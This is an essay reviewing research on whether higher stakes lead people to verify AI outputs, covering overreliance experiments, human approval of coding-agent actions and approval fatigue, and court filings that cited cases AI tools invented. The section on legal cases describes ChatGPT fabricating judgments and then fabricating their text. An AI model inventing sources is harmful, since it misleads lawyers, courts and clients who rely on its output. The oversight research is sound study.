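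In the revised experiment, people spent the additional time on their first decisions, which they made before seeing the AI's advice. They were working harder, but they can't have spent that time checking the AI's answer.

*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026), a separate paper with the same main title, measured how long participants spent with the AI's advice on screen. The 52 participants diagnosed an invented bone disease from "X-rays" of computer-generated creatures made of blocks. A creature had the disease if it showed at least two symptoms from a list. Participants diagnosed 40 images alone, then diagnosed them again with help from an AI system that was wrong about 12.

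Twenty-four participants read that the disease was mild and the treatment carried little risk, and their bonus was £1.50. The other 28 read that the disease was life-threatening and the treatment invasive. They could earn £4.50, but would start to lose it if their accuracy fell below 90%. Johnson eventually paid everyone the full £4.50.

With AI advice, the raised-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis than the low-stakes group and accepted more of the wrong advice. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Johnson had predicted longer decisions, but also higher accuracy and less overreliance.

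The most informative cases are those where a participant first made the right diagnosis and then saw wrong advice. In the low-stakes group, the odds of keeping the right diagnosis roughly tripled with each standard deviation of additional time taken. Johnson writes that people in the raised-stakes group increasingly deferred to wrong advice the longer they took, but combining the published estimates gives an odds ratio of about 1 for that group, so the safer conclusion is that the additional time didn't help them.

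One possible reason is that looking again gave participants no new evidence. Someone who sees one clear symptom and one doubtful one can study the image for another minute and still be unsure. If a mistake seems more serious, they may be more inclined to resolve the doubt by accepting the AI's opinion. Johnson suggests similar explanations, including that people may feel less responsible for a shared decision, but the experiment did not test them.

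Both groups gave the diagnosis a median importance of 5 out of 5, so the raised-stakes group may not have thought more was at stake. Its members may have been more nervous about the money. The study had only 52 participants, so the difference in overreliance also needs replication.

Still, these two papers are a good reason not to treat effort as verification. To verify an output, a person needs evidence that would look different if the output were wrong. Following a route through a maze provides such evidence, as does opening the source an answer cites. Rereading a fluent answer usually provides much less. A bank that records how long employees spend on each approval would learn something about their effort, but not whether they compared the payment with the invoice.

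Experiments are more useful when they record what people consult. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants could open links or search the internet before deciding whether to accept an AI answer, and the researchers logged both. How much people checked depended on how the AI system displayed its uncertainty. One participant didn't check because the tool seemed to have summarised all the key information. The experiment did not vary the stakes, but one that did could use the same kind of logs to test whether people open more sources when more money depends on the answer.

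### Pay combined with feedback

The clearest improvement in how people used AI advice came from an experiment that combined pay with feedback. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people reasoning questions in which the first answer that comes to mind is often wrong. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat alone would cost $1.10. The right answer is 5 cents, which anyone can check by adding up the prices.

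Participants could ask a chatbot for help. Hidden instructions made it answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. In the third study, 238 of the 450 participants earned $0.20 and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately after each question whether they had been right. The other 212 got neither the bonus nor the feedback.

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
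|---|---|---|
| Wrong chatbot answers that users rejected | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Right chatbot answers that users followed | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Right answers when the available chatbot was faulty | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Right answers when the available chatbot was accurate | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Right answers on a question without a chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

People with the bonus and feedback rejected more of the chatbot's wrong answers and followed more of its right ones, as appropriate reliance requires, so they had not simply become suspicious of everything it produced. But those who consulted the chatbot still followed well over half of its wrong answers.

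Judging by the last row of the table, part of the improvement seems to come from thinking harder about the questions, which people also did without AI. The bonus and feedback raised accuracy by about 22 percentage points when people had no chatbot, and by about 15 points when they had a faulty one. People still did much worse with a faulty chatbot than without one.

Shaw and Nave always gave the bonus and the feedback together, so their study doesn't show how much each contributed. The two should work differently, because a bonus gives people a reason to be right, but only feedback gives them information about how often the chatbot is wrong.

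Feedback can quickly change how much a user should trust a chatbot. Suppose a user is 90% sure that a chatbot gets 95% of such questions right, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it gets only half of them right. The user expects it to be right about 90% of the time. If feedback shows that two of the first four answers were wrong, the user should be only about 25% sure that the chatbot has the higher accuracy, and should expect it to be right about 61% of the time. Without feedback, the user has no reason to revise the first estimate, however large the bonus.

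This matters because, in Lijo's model, people who underestimate the error rate check too little. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave participants feedback only during training, yet the larger bonus still reduced overreliance after the feedback had stopped. But feedback in training isn't enough by itself, since Johnson's participants also saw the correct diagnoses while practising.

Office workers seldom get feedback within seconds. Someone who files a wrong meeting summary may never hear about it, and after a year without complaints may conclude that the summaries are reliable. An employer that already audits a few random drafts each week could partly fix this by telling workers which errors they missed. But this feedback would be slower than in the experiment, and nobody has shown that it would work as well.

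Giving people more time, by contrast, would probably not be enough to get them to reject wrong answers. In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, with 485 participants, a 30-second limit made people less accurate overall, but those who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often with the limit (72.3% of the time) as without it (74.6%).

### Asking less, but seldom saying "I don't know"

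When people can't check an answer, it may be best not to use it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, gave people that option in five experiments with 3,132 participants in total. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*, and chose details that the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

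The first two experiments offered no reward for accuracy. In the first, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could ask the AI model. In the second, the figures were 44% and 3%.

The later experiments added stakes. In Study 3 (843 participants), a right answer earned $0.10, a wrong one lost $0.10, and "I don't know" cost nothing. Participants with these stakes saw a reminder of them at every question. The table shows the average results, with the share of wrong answers calculated from the other two shares.

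| | Said "I don't know" | Right | Wrong | Requests for AI advice, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no stakes | 32% | 28% | 40% | – |
| No AI, stakes | 41% | 27% | 32% | – |
| AI available, no stakes | 2% | 11% | 87% | 5.27 |
| AI available, stakes | 8% | 16% | 76% | 4.53 |

Stakes made people with AI ask for less advice, answer more questions correctly and admit more often that they didn't know. These improvements were small compared with the effect of having AI. With money at stake, people without AI declined to answer about five times as often as people with it. Under the payment rule, participants with AI would have lost an average of about 6 cents per question, compared with half a cent for those without it.

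In an experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues, higher stakes raised the share of "I don't know" answers by about 9 percentage points without AI and 6 points with it. The researchers had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of stakes, but the difference they found could easily be due to chance.

It is less clear what people did differently when money was at stake. The share of questions on which they asked for advice fell by about 12 percentage points, while the combined share of right answers and "I don't know" rose by about 11 points. Avoiding the AI could therefore explain nearly the whole change, even if nobody judged its advice better. But in Study 4, which had 853 participants, the advice appeared automatically, and stakes still doubled the share of right answers from 7% to 14%, so some people must have ignored wrong advice that was on their screen.

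Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants looked up answers elsewhere. If higher stakes had led many people to do that, participants without AI should also have improved, but in Studies 3 and 4 they didn't. Participants with AI probably did better because they rejected its advice more often, not because they verified it.

Confidence ratings from Study 2 (812 participants) help explain why so few people declined to answer. Without stakes, average confidence was about 30 out of 100 for people without AI and 76 for people with it. With stakes, people with AI still averaged 73.5, although only 17% of their answers were right. Under these rules, people gain money on average by answering whenever their chance of being right is above 50%, so someone who feels 73.5% sure should expect to gain nearly 5 cents. These participants may have cared about the money but seen no reason to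 say "I don't know".

Trusting the AI was arguably reasonable. Unlike the researchers, the participants didn't know that it would nearly always be wrong about these details, and chatbots answer many film questions correctly. Some stronger models, including GPT-5.5, often got most of these questions right. The experiments show that people with a bad adviser rarely say "I don't know", even when wrong answers cost them money. They can't show whether people would be just as reluctant to say it with an AI system that is usually right, or whether that reluctance would be a mistake.

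### Why the results differ

The results seem to differ mostly because people could check the answers in some experiments and not in others. Higher stakes helped people rely on the AI more appropriately for mazes and reasoning questions, where someone who tries harder can discover that the AI is wrong. Higher stakes did not reliably help with hotel reviews, where participants had nothing to check against, or with Johnson's images, where the symptoms could be hard to judge. Participants also could not check the answers to the film questions during the experiment. The most useful response there was to decline to answer, and higher stakes led people to do so slightly more often.

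This agrees with the earlier model of checking, in which higher stakes justify more time only if that time finds errors. But the experiments also differ in their participants, payments and AI systems, so comparing them is only suggestive. Comparisons within the maze experiments are better evidence, because Vasconcelos and colleagues changed how hard the check was and kept most other things the same. Still, they reported the effects of the bonus and the highlighted route separately, so we don't know whether the bonus helped more when people saw the highlighted route.

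The size of the payments explains much less. Johnson offered a bonus of up to £4.50 on top of a £5 fee, and people became more overreliant. Shaw and Nave offered $0.20 a question plus a lottery ticket, and people became better at rejecting wrong answers. These sums are trivial compared with a lost job or an injured patient, so we may learn little from them about what people do when a lot is at stake. But if small payments failed to motivate people, both of Johnson's groups should have behaved alike.

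Stakes may also matter more when people can connect them to a particular answer. Johnson based the bonus on accuracy across all 40 answers, so one mistake lowered a participant's accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points. Participants could make several mistakes before they lost any money, and once their accuracy fell below 75% they had nothing more to lose. Shaw and Nave paid for each answer separately. Marcoccia and colleagues mentioned the payment rule only once in Study 2, and the rate of "I don't know" answers stayed at 1–2% among people with AI. In Study 3, which reminded people of the rule at every question, stakes raised that rate from 2% to 8%. The reminders may have contributed to the increase, but Study 3 also dropped the confidence ratings, which might have encouraged people to guess in Study 2.

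Paying people per answer is not enough either, since Haduong and Smith also charged them for each mistake. A participant who knows what a mistake costs but can't tell whether a review is fake has little basis for deciding whether to rely on the AI.

Older research on AI advice can't settle much of this because participants seldom had a real stake. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which online workers made decisions with AI help. In about four in ten, the researchers mentioned a basic payment but no bonus. A participant paid a flat $2.50 has no more to lose when told that a decision concerns a patient's life than when rating films. Kaur and colleagues add that when researchers pay a bonus, participants may respond more to the money than to the apparent seriousness of the decision.

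Money is also a poor substitute for having to answer to someone. Marcoccia and colleagues cite Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), who found that people relied less on automated aids when they were accountable for accuracy. A nurse who expects to explain a dose to a doctor is more like those people than like someone who might lose 10 cents.

### What people say about their own checking

Workers often say that they pay more attention when a mistake would matter. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which knowledge workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. The survey covered 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. They described 936 tasks and said they had thought critically in about 59% of them.

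When the workers explained why, 116 of them mentioned avoiding bad outcomes. One used ChatGPT to help write a record of professional training for pharmacists, and double-checked it for fear of being suspended. This fits the rule of thumb, although here the person checking is also the one a mistake would hurt. The earlier model of delegation predicts more checking in that case than when a mistake would mostly hurt somebody else.

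Other answers show how the rule can fail. Fifty-five workers skipped critical thinking because the task seemed trivial. One of their examples was a summary of meeting minutes, but such a summary was far from trivial in Microsoft's example of the launch delay. Another 58 found AI answers hard to inspect, for instance because they didn't know the subject, and 44 lacked time. A sales representative said that missing a daily quota could mean losing the job, so for that worker high stakes were a reason to work faster and check less.

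The survey's researchers also raise an objection to the rule. People who think critically only when the stakes are high may get too little practice to do it well then. This seems plausible, but the survey didn't follow anyone over time. It also relied on self-reports, and someone who remembers double-checking an important document may have forgotten the ones they didn't check. The statistical analysis covered confidence, task type and personal characteristics, but not stakes.

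Blanchard and colleagues reviewed research relevant to AI advisers that organisations provide, such as a hospital's medical assistant or an airline's chatbot. They separate three things that researchers often mix up: suspecting that an answer is wrong, trying to verify it, and relying on it. Someone can suspect an error and still rely on the answer because checking takes too long, or can reject a correct answer without checking anything.

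Blanchard and colleagues classified all 18 studies in their review as examining reliance, but only six as examining verification. The other 12 can show whether people followed an answer, but not whether they checked it. They also found that no study had compared different kinds of content in the same experiment. Studies that used medical questions, for example, used only those, so they can't show whether the same person would check a medical answer more carefully than a restaurant tip.

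According to the review, cited sources tend to reduce reliance on wrong answers because they make checking easier, while explanations without sources can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. General warnings work poorly. In one trial, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Telling people where a particular AI system tends to fail looks more promising, perhaps because it gives them some idea of how likely the answer in front of them is to be wrong.

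### What nobody has tested

None of the experiments that varied the stakes involved experts whose mistakes could harm someone else. A doctor who reviews AI advice has training that Johnson's participants lacked, and can order another test or ask a colleague. The doctor may also be tired, overconfident or worried about being sued. These differences could change the results in either direction, so we can't assume that professionals will behave like online workers or that they will be more careful.

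Researchers can't ethically let a wrong answer injure a patient to see whether doctors check more. But they could give doctors realistic cases with planted errors, have them justify their decisions to a senior colleague, and log which records they open. They could also deduct money from a charity donation when participants make mistakes, so that the mistakes hurt someone else. The stakes would still be far lower than a patient's life, but both methods would resemble a doctor's situation more than a personal bonus does.

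The experiments also didn't test the rule's central choice, which is how to divide limited time among outputs with different stakes. Most gave each participant only one level of stakes. Vasconcelos and colleagues, and Haduong and Smith in their first version, gave the same people both levels, but in separate blocks. An office worker with 20 drafts and one hour might have to choose which three to check. Someone could respond well to a larger bonus for a single answer and still choose the wrong three drafts, for example by picking the shortest.

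An experiment on whether people choose which outputs to check by their stakes would need to mix important and unimportant outputs, show people the stakes of each, and record which ones they open. Some of the important outputs should also be hard to check, because otherwise researchers couldn't tell whether people were choosing by stakes or by convenience. Giving some participants feedback without a bonus, and others a bonus without feedback, would show which matters more.

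Records of ordinary chatbot conversations can't fill the gap because they seldom include the stakes. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, found that users questioned or disputed the AI in 28.7% of their replies to checkable answers, but the records did not show whether anyone clicked on a source or what depended on the answer. Usage records from coding agents are more helpful because they can show which actions people approve one by one and which they let run without individual approval.

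## Coding agents: which actions people choose to approve

A coding agent is an AI system that does programming work by acting on a computer. To fix a bug, it might search the project's files, edit two of them, run the tests, read the error messages and try again. Each step is a tool call, a request from the AI model to other software. An approval prompt pauses the agent before a step and shows the user the proposed action, such as a command to run. The user then allows or refuses it.

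Developers who use coding agents have to verify the agent's steps as well as the finished code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, point out that a step can have effects that never appear in the code, such as deleting data. In one afternoon a developer may see dozens of approval prompts with very different stakes and have to decide how closely to read each one, a kind of choice that the experiments on stakes did not include.

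### Two sets of records

The main evidence on how people handle approvals is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which uses two sources. The first is Claude Code, the company's own coding agent. Anthropic can follow its sessions from start to finish, but it is a single product that people use overwhelmingly for programming. The second is the public API, through which thousands of customers run their own agents on Anthropic's models. The sample of 998,481 tool calls from the API is more varied, but Anthropic can't reliably link the calls into sessions. Claude classified the data, and privacy limits kept the researchers from checking its classifications against the underlying records.

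In Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn runs from a user's message to the agent's next stop, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

Experience may not explain all of this. The figures cover accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out in February averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been different from the start. Claude Code also asked for approval of every action by default, so some people may have needed time to find the setting they wanted.

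On the public API, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The 73% is best read as an upper limit, because Claude sometimes labeled calls as involving a human when none was involved. But some customers may review the work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

These two shares don't show whether people supervise the actions that matter most. Of every 1,000 calls, about 8 were irreversible and 270 had no apparent human involvement. The 270 could include all 8 or none of them.

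### Complex tasks and risky ones

People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. This doesn't necessarily contradict the rule of thumb, because a task's complexity doesn't determine how much harm a mistake would do. One of Anthropic's examples of a complex task is writing a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. A failed attempt may waste only an afternoon. Editing a single line counts as minimal complexity, but if that line sets a price in an online shop and the agent misplaces the decimal point, the shop could sell a €200 coat for €20.

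Anthropic suggests two reasons for the difference, and neither involves stakes. Complex tasks have too many steps for people to approve one by one, and they may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

The study's risk scores come closer to testing the rule. Claude scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, meaning how independently the agent seemed to be acting. The researchers then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the scores in each. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while automated cryptocurrency trading averaged 2.2 and 7.7. Few clusters scored high on both, as one would expect if people gave agents less independence when a mistake could do more harm.

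However, few clusters scored high for risk, so few could score high for both risk and autonomy even if users ignored the stakes. If 5% of clusters were risky and 20% were highly autonomous, we would expect only 1% to be both by chance.

A model also scored each action separately, so an agent that wrongly deletes 5,000 customer records one at a time might get 5,000 modest scores. A cluster's average can also hide one disastrous action. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades took place, and it believes that many of the riskiest actions were safety tests. The near-empty corner of the chart is therefore weak evidence that people decide what to supervise by how serious the consequences could be.

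### Watching more selectively, or no longer looking

Anthropic infers that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent work, intervening when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions supports this, since people who had stopped watching would have little reason to interrupt more often. Independent records of Claude Code sessions in *SWE-chat* (2026) also suggest that users stay involved. Users interrupted 3.5–5.2% of turns and objected to the agent's work after about 46% of their requests, even when they relied on the agent to write all the code.

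Most interruptions seem to be about getting the task done. In Anthropic's data, people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 65% said they intervened when an agent misunderstood the task, and 34% when it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

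Interrupting an agent also does little to prevent quick mistakes. A developer can stop a twenty-minute rewrite that is going in the wrong direction, but a command that deletes a database table may finish before anyone has read it.

The other reading is that people have largely stopped looking at individual actions. Developers themselves describe something in between. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests. About 77% said they check more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which is what the rule recommends. A third said they had become less careful over time. The true share may be higher, because people often miss their own lapses. The 12 people interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) could describe paying less attention to an AI system but might not have recognised it at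 the time.

Wu and colleagues asked about seven types of action separately. Only 21% of developers often let agents read passwords or other sensitive files without close review, compared with 36% for access to the internet or other outside services. Developers therefore seem to distinguish between types of action, though the difference is modest.

Other results from the survey fit the rule badly. Sixty-five of the developers worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven types of action, they reported approving actions without close review more often than the other developers did. They may have had safeguards that made this reasonable, such as a separate test environment. The survey also relied on what people remembered. Even so, the result doesn't fit well with the idea that people automatically become more careful when more is at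 stake.

Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code weren't clearly more careful when approving its actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. This difference could easily be due to chance.

How much autonomy an agent got also depended more on the developer than on the type of work. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in autonomy, and differences between activities, such as testing or security work, explained about 2%. Some of the remaining 70% might come from developers adjusting autonomy to the stakes of particular jobs, but the survey can't show whether they did. A company that lets each developer decide how much autonomy to allow will probably get very different levels of supervision for the same work.

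*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers before and after their projects began using agents. Their code reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did reviews in projects without agents, so agents may not have caused the change. Testing improved slightly after projects adopted agents. The findings on code review can't show how carefully people read approval prompts.

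### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many similar prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of prompts and describes a mode that reserves automated checks for actions that could do real harm. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the acceptance rate at 97%. By then, a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

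A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since most commands may be harmless. Testing for carelessness requires planting some mistakes to see whether people catch them, as it does with officials who never overrule a system's recommendations.

In an Anthropic study of 1,053 paid testers, researchers changed the text of one approval prompt during each tester's coding session to show a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

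The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Some of the decline during sessions could come from differences between people, because those who click quickly get through more prompts. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was moving users away from manual approval. Even if people were three times as good at catching dangerous commands in their own work, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

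Fatigue is probably not the whole explanation, because the same users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans. A developer can compare a plan with what they wanted, but an approval prompt often shows only a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that 31 involved prompts with too little information. For example, a command that runs a script can look routine when the user hasn't seen the instructions inside the script, and reading the prompt more carefully wouldn't reveal what is at stake. In 80 of the 290 reports, including some of those 31, users had turned on automatic approval.

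Catching mistakes through constant prompts also takes a lot of time. Suppose a developer answers 100 prompts a day, spends five seconds on each, and sees one dangerous command per 10,000 prompts. After 100 working days, the developer has spent about 14 hours on prompts and seen one dangerous command. If they catch 13.6% of such commands, each catch takes about 100 hours of answering prompts. If the agent asked about only one action in 100, the developer could spend two minutes on the one daily prompt and still save more than six minutes a day.

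That would be better only if the one prompt was about the right action. The makers of Cursor, another coding tool, have the same aim. Gomes and McPeak write in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts, and that agents should slow down only when the stakes are higher. Both companies have a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but the arithmetic supports their aim if someone can identify the few actions that need approval.

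### Reversibility as a test

One way to choose these actions is to ask whether anyone could undo them. This is often easier to judge than the stakes, because it depends on things like whether a backup exists. If Anthropic's figure of 0.8% is roughly right, it would also leave few prompts. Salerno and colleagues found that developers already consider whether they can undo an action, as well as what kind of action it is. One interviewee relied on backups to make mistakes recoverable.

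Easy reversal reduces the harm a missed error does. In the earlier example from Lijo's model, an error took five minutes to find on average. If a missed error took up only five minutes more than one repaired at once, checking in advance would never save time, however often the agent was wrong.

The test works well for an edit to a file under version control, software such as Git that keeps earlier versions of a project. Suppose the agent misplaces the decimal point in the coat's price while working on a private copy of the shop's code. The developer can see every changed line before releasing the new version and can restore the old price with one command. Approving each edit as the agent makes it would add very little, as long as somebody looks at the changes before release.

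Once the new version is live, the same test is misleading. The developer can still restore the old price in seconds, but that doesn't reverse sales already made. By then 300 customers may have bought the coat for €20, and the shop would have to either lose €54,000 on those orders or cancel them and deal with the angry customers.

For the same reason, the share of actions with irreversible consequences could be well above 0.8%. Claude classified individual calls and often couldn't know who would later act on the result. An edit to a price file, for example, looks reversible whether or not the shop is open.

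Reading a file can also cause harm that can't be undone, even though it changes nothing in the file. If an agent reads a password and includes it in a message to an outside service, nobody can take the password back. Nearly all of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues were more willing to grant read-only access, but most seem to recognise this danger, since 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data.

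Reversibility therefore works better combined with a judgment about consequences than on its own. Canada's guide on AI agents lets an action skip review only if it is low-impact and easy to reverse. For the price edit, a developer could ask whether customers would see the new price before anyone at the shop noticed a mistake. If so, the edit needs approval, even though it changes only one line.

Even when few prompts remain, people must still read them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 35 people without a software background set rules for an agent in a simulated working day. The rules covered spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. For 81% of the rules, people chose to have the agent ask them each time. They then approved two-thirds of the prompts for actions beyond the assigned task.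 For example, 17 of the 29 people who were asked let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet.

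## Invented citations in court: high stakes in plain view

An approval prompt often doesn't show what is at stake, but a lawyer who files a document in court knows that a client could lose money, a home or their freedom because of a mistake. Lawyers cite earlier judgments to support their arguments, and checking that one exists usually takes a minute or two. If people check more when the stakes are high, invented judgments should rarely reach a judge.

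The best-known failure is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 ruling in a New York injury claim against an airline. According to Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases*, the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT because their research subscription was limited, and cited at least six judgments that didn't exist. Midpage's *Mata v. Avianca* explains that one lawyer did the research and wrote the filing but couldn't practise in that federal court, so a colleague signed it without any real check. When the court asked for copies of the judgments, the lawyers supplied text that ChatGPT had also made up. Asking ChatGPT again was useless as a check because it had invented the cases. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly, and wrote that the matter would have looked quite different if they had owned up promptly.

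### Five cases that nobody could find

In June 2025, two judges in England's High Court examined a similar failure in *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025). Frederick Ayinde wanted the council to house him while it reviewed its decision that he wasn't a priority. A small charity, Haringey Law Centre, represented him and hired a barrister who was still in training.

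The barrister wrote and signed the legal argument, which cited five judgments that didn't exist. The reference number given for one of them, El Gendi, belonged to a case about a charity's business rates. The barrister also wrote that the council had to house someone during a review, but under the statute it only "may" do so.

The law centre didn't check the barrister's citations and had never checked any barrister's. Neither the supervising solicitor nor the paralegal on the case had considered that a barrister would rely on judgments that didn't exist. The barrister said that nobody had checked any of her written work during the second half of her training, though her chambers disputed her account of poor supervision.

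The error came out because the council's solicitor tried to read the cases. On February 4, 2025, he wrote that he couldn't find them. The law centre asked the barrister for copies several times and never got any. In March the barrister drafted a reply to the council, said she was still learning, and asked if someone could review it. The law centre's solicitor told the paralegal to change "I" and "me" to "we" and send it. The reply called the citations "cosmetic errors".

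The council had already housed Ayinde by the time its claim for costs reached a judge in April, so the invented cases seem to have done him little harm. The judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each. In June the High Court referred the barrister and the solicitor to their regulators. It found enough evidence to start contempt proceedings against the barrister but decided not to, partly because she was so junior.

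Nobody has established where the five cases came from. The barrister denied using AI tools for her research, and later said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising what they were. The High Court saw no evidence for that and concluded that she had either cited fake cases deliberately or used AI and denied it untruthfully.

Other clients have lost more. A federal judge in New York ended a case as a sanction for false AI citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. The lawyer also had to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered the false citations.

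### A client, a prosecutor and two judges

In the same judgment, the High Court dealt with a second case, in which Hamad Al-Haroun was suing a bank for £89.4 million. He did his own legal research, partly with AI tools, and his solicitor copied the results into a witness statement without checking them. A barrister who saw the papers advised against the application, but apparently didn't point out that some of the cases were fake. A court assistant then checked 45 citations and found that 18 of the cases didn't exist, including a supposed ruling by the judge who was reading the papers.

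Prosecutors have made the same mistake. In April 2026, a senior prosecutor in England decided to continue prosecuting a boy, now 14, for something he allegedly did when he was 11. Her written reasons cited a nonexistent Court of Appeal judgment three times, according to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026), which draws on the court's ruling. The chief prosecutor for the area confirmed the decision six days later. The boy's lawyers found the error only after they received the document in October. The judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled that the error hadn't changed the outcome. The *Guardian* understands that the citation came from an AI answer in an internet search. The prosecution service had already put at least one other fictitious case before the High Court, according to Rose's *CPS puts another fictitious case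 before High Court* (2026).

The EU's AI Act puts judges' research tools in a stricter class than lawyers' tools, but judges have no better record of catching such errors. In October 2025, two US federal judges, Henry Wingate and Julien Neals, admitted that their staff had used generative AI to draft faulty orders. The orders misquoted state law and mentioned people who had nothing to do with the case, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Neither order had gone through the judges' usual review (Reuters, 2025), which might have caught the mistakes. Neals said that an intern had used AI, and he withdrew his order when someone pointed out the errors.

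### What the database counts

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, had found 2,334 such cases by late November 2026. He includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented AI material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. He leaves out accusations that no court took up and fake citations with no link to AI.

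The count therefore misses every invented case that nobody noticed, and those that a judge noticed but didn't mention. Many of the cases it does include involve people who aren't lawyers. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the list in October and found that 885 of the 1,492 US entries involved people representing themselves, while 587 involved lawyers. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a separate collection of 100 confirmed or suspected British incidents, provisionally reports that 64% involved people without a lawyer.

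The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models. He also thinks there aren't many cases, all things considered. But in July 2025, when he had found 206, he told NPR (2025) he suspected there were many more.

Both statements could be true, because a count of cases isn't an error rate. There were 1,273 cases in the first three quarters of 2026. If people filed 100,000 documents with AI help in that time, courts caught invented material in about one in 80. If they filed ten million, it was about one in 8,000. Nobody knows how many they filed. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) relays a proposal to make US courts report every AI-related sanction to a central office. That would give a better count of the failures, but the number of documents filed with AI help would still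 be unknown.

### Why nobody looked

Some of these cases happened because people didn't know AI makes mistakes. Al-Haroun told the court he had been completely confident in his research. But many of the lawyers had heard the warnings. The barrister in Ayinde's case said she knew AI wasn't a reliable source. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and still filed quotations that didn't exist.

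In the lawyers' cases, the false belief was more often about a person. The law centre trusted its barrister and Al-Haroun's solicitor trusted his client, so neither asked how often AI gets citations wrong. Overtrust is the more harmful mistake in Lijo's model, and it's easy to make when a colleague's name is on the AI output.

Divided responsibility has the best support in the records. In Mata, in both English cases from 2025 and in the prosecution of the boy, someone who hadn't looked up the citations signed or approved work that another person had researched. The same happened at K&L Gates, a large international firm, whose lawyers "failed to check the validity of the research sent to them", according to a Californian ruling quoted in the High Court's judgment.

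Two lawyers, like the two officers who confirm a face match, catch more errors than one only if both check. If each assumes the other has checked, every invented citation gets through. But that assumption can't explain the hundreds of cases in which people represented themselves, often with nobody to share the work. They may not know where to look up decisions. A taxpayer who gave a British tribunal nine invented decisions had never heard of the free websites that publish real ones.

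There is less evidence for time pressure. The law centre was overstretched and its barrister was very busy. In Delaware, a local lawyer escaped a fine after saying he had received a brief with false citations at the last minute, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. But lack of time can't explain what lawyers did once someone had pointed out the problem. Ayinde's lawyers had eight weeks between the council's first letter and the hearing to look up five cases. In the Californian case, the lawyers removed the two fake citations the judge had queried but resubmitted the brief with several others still in it.

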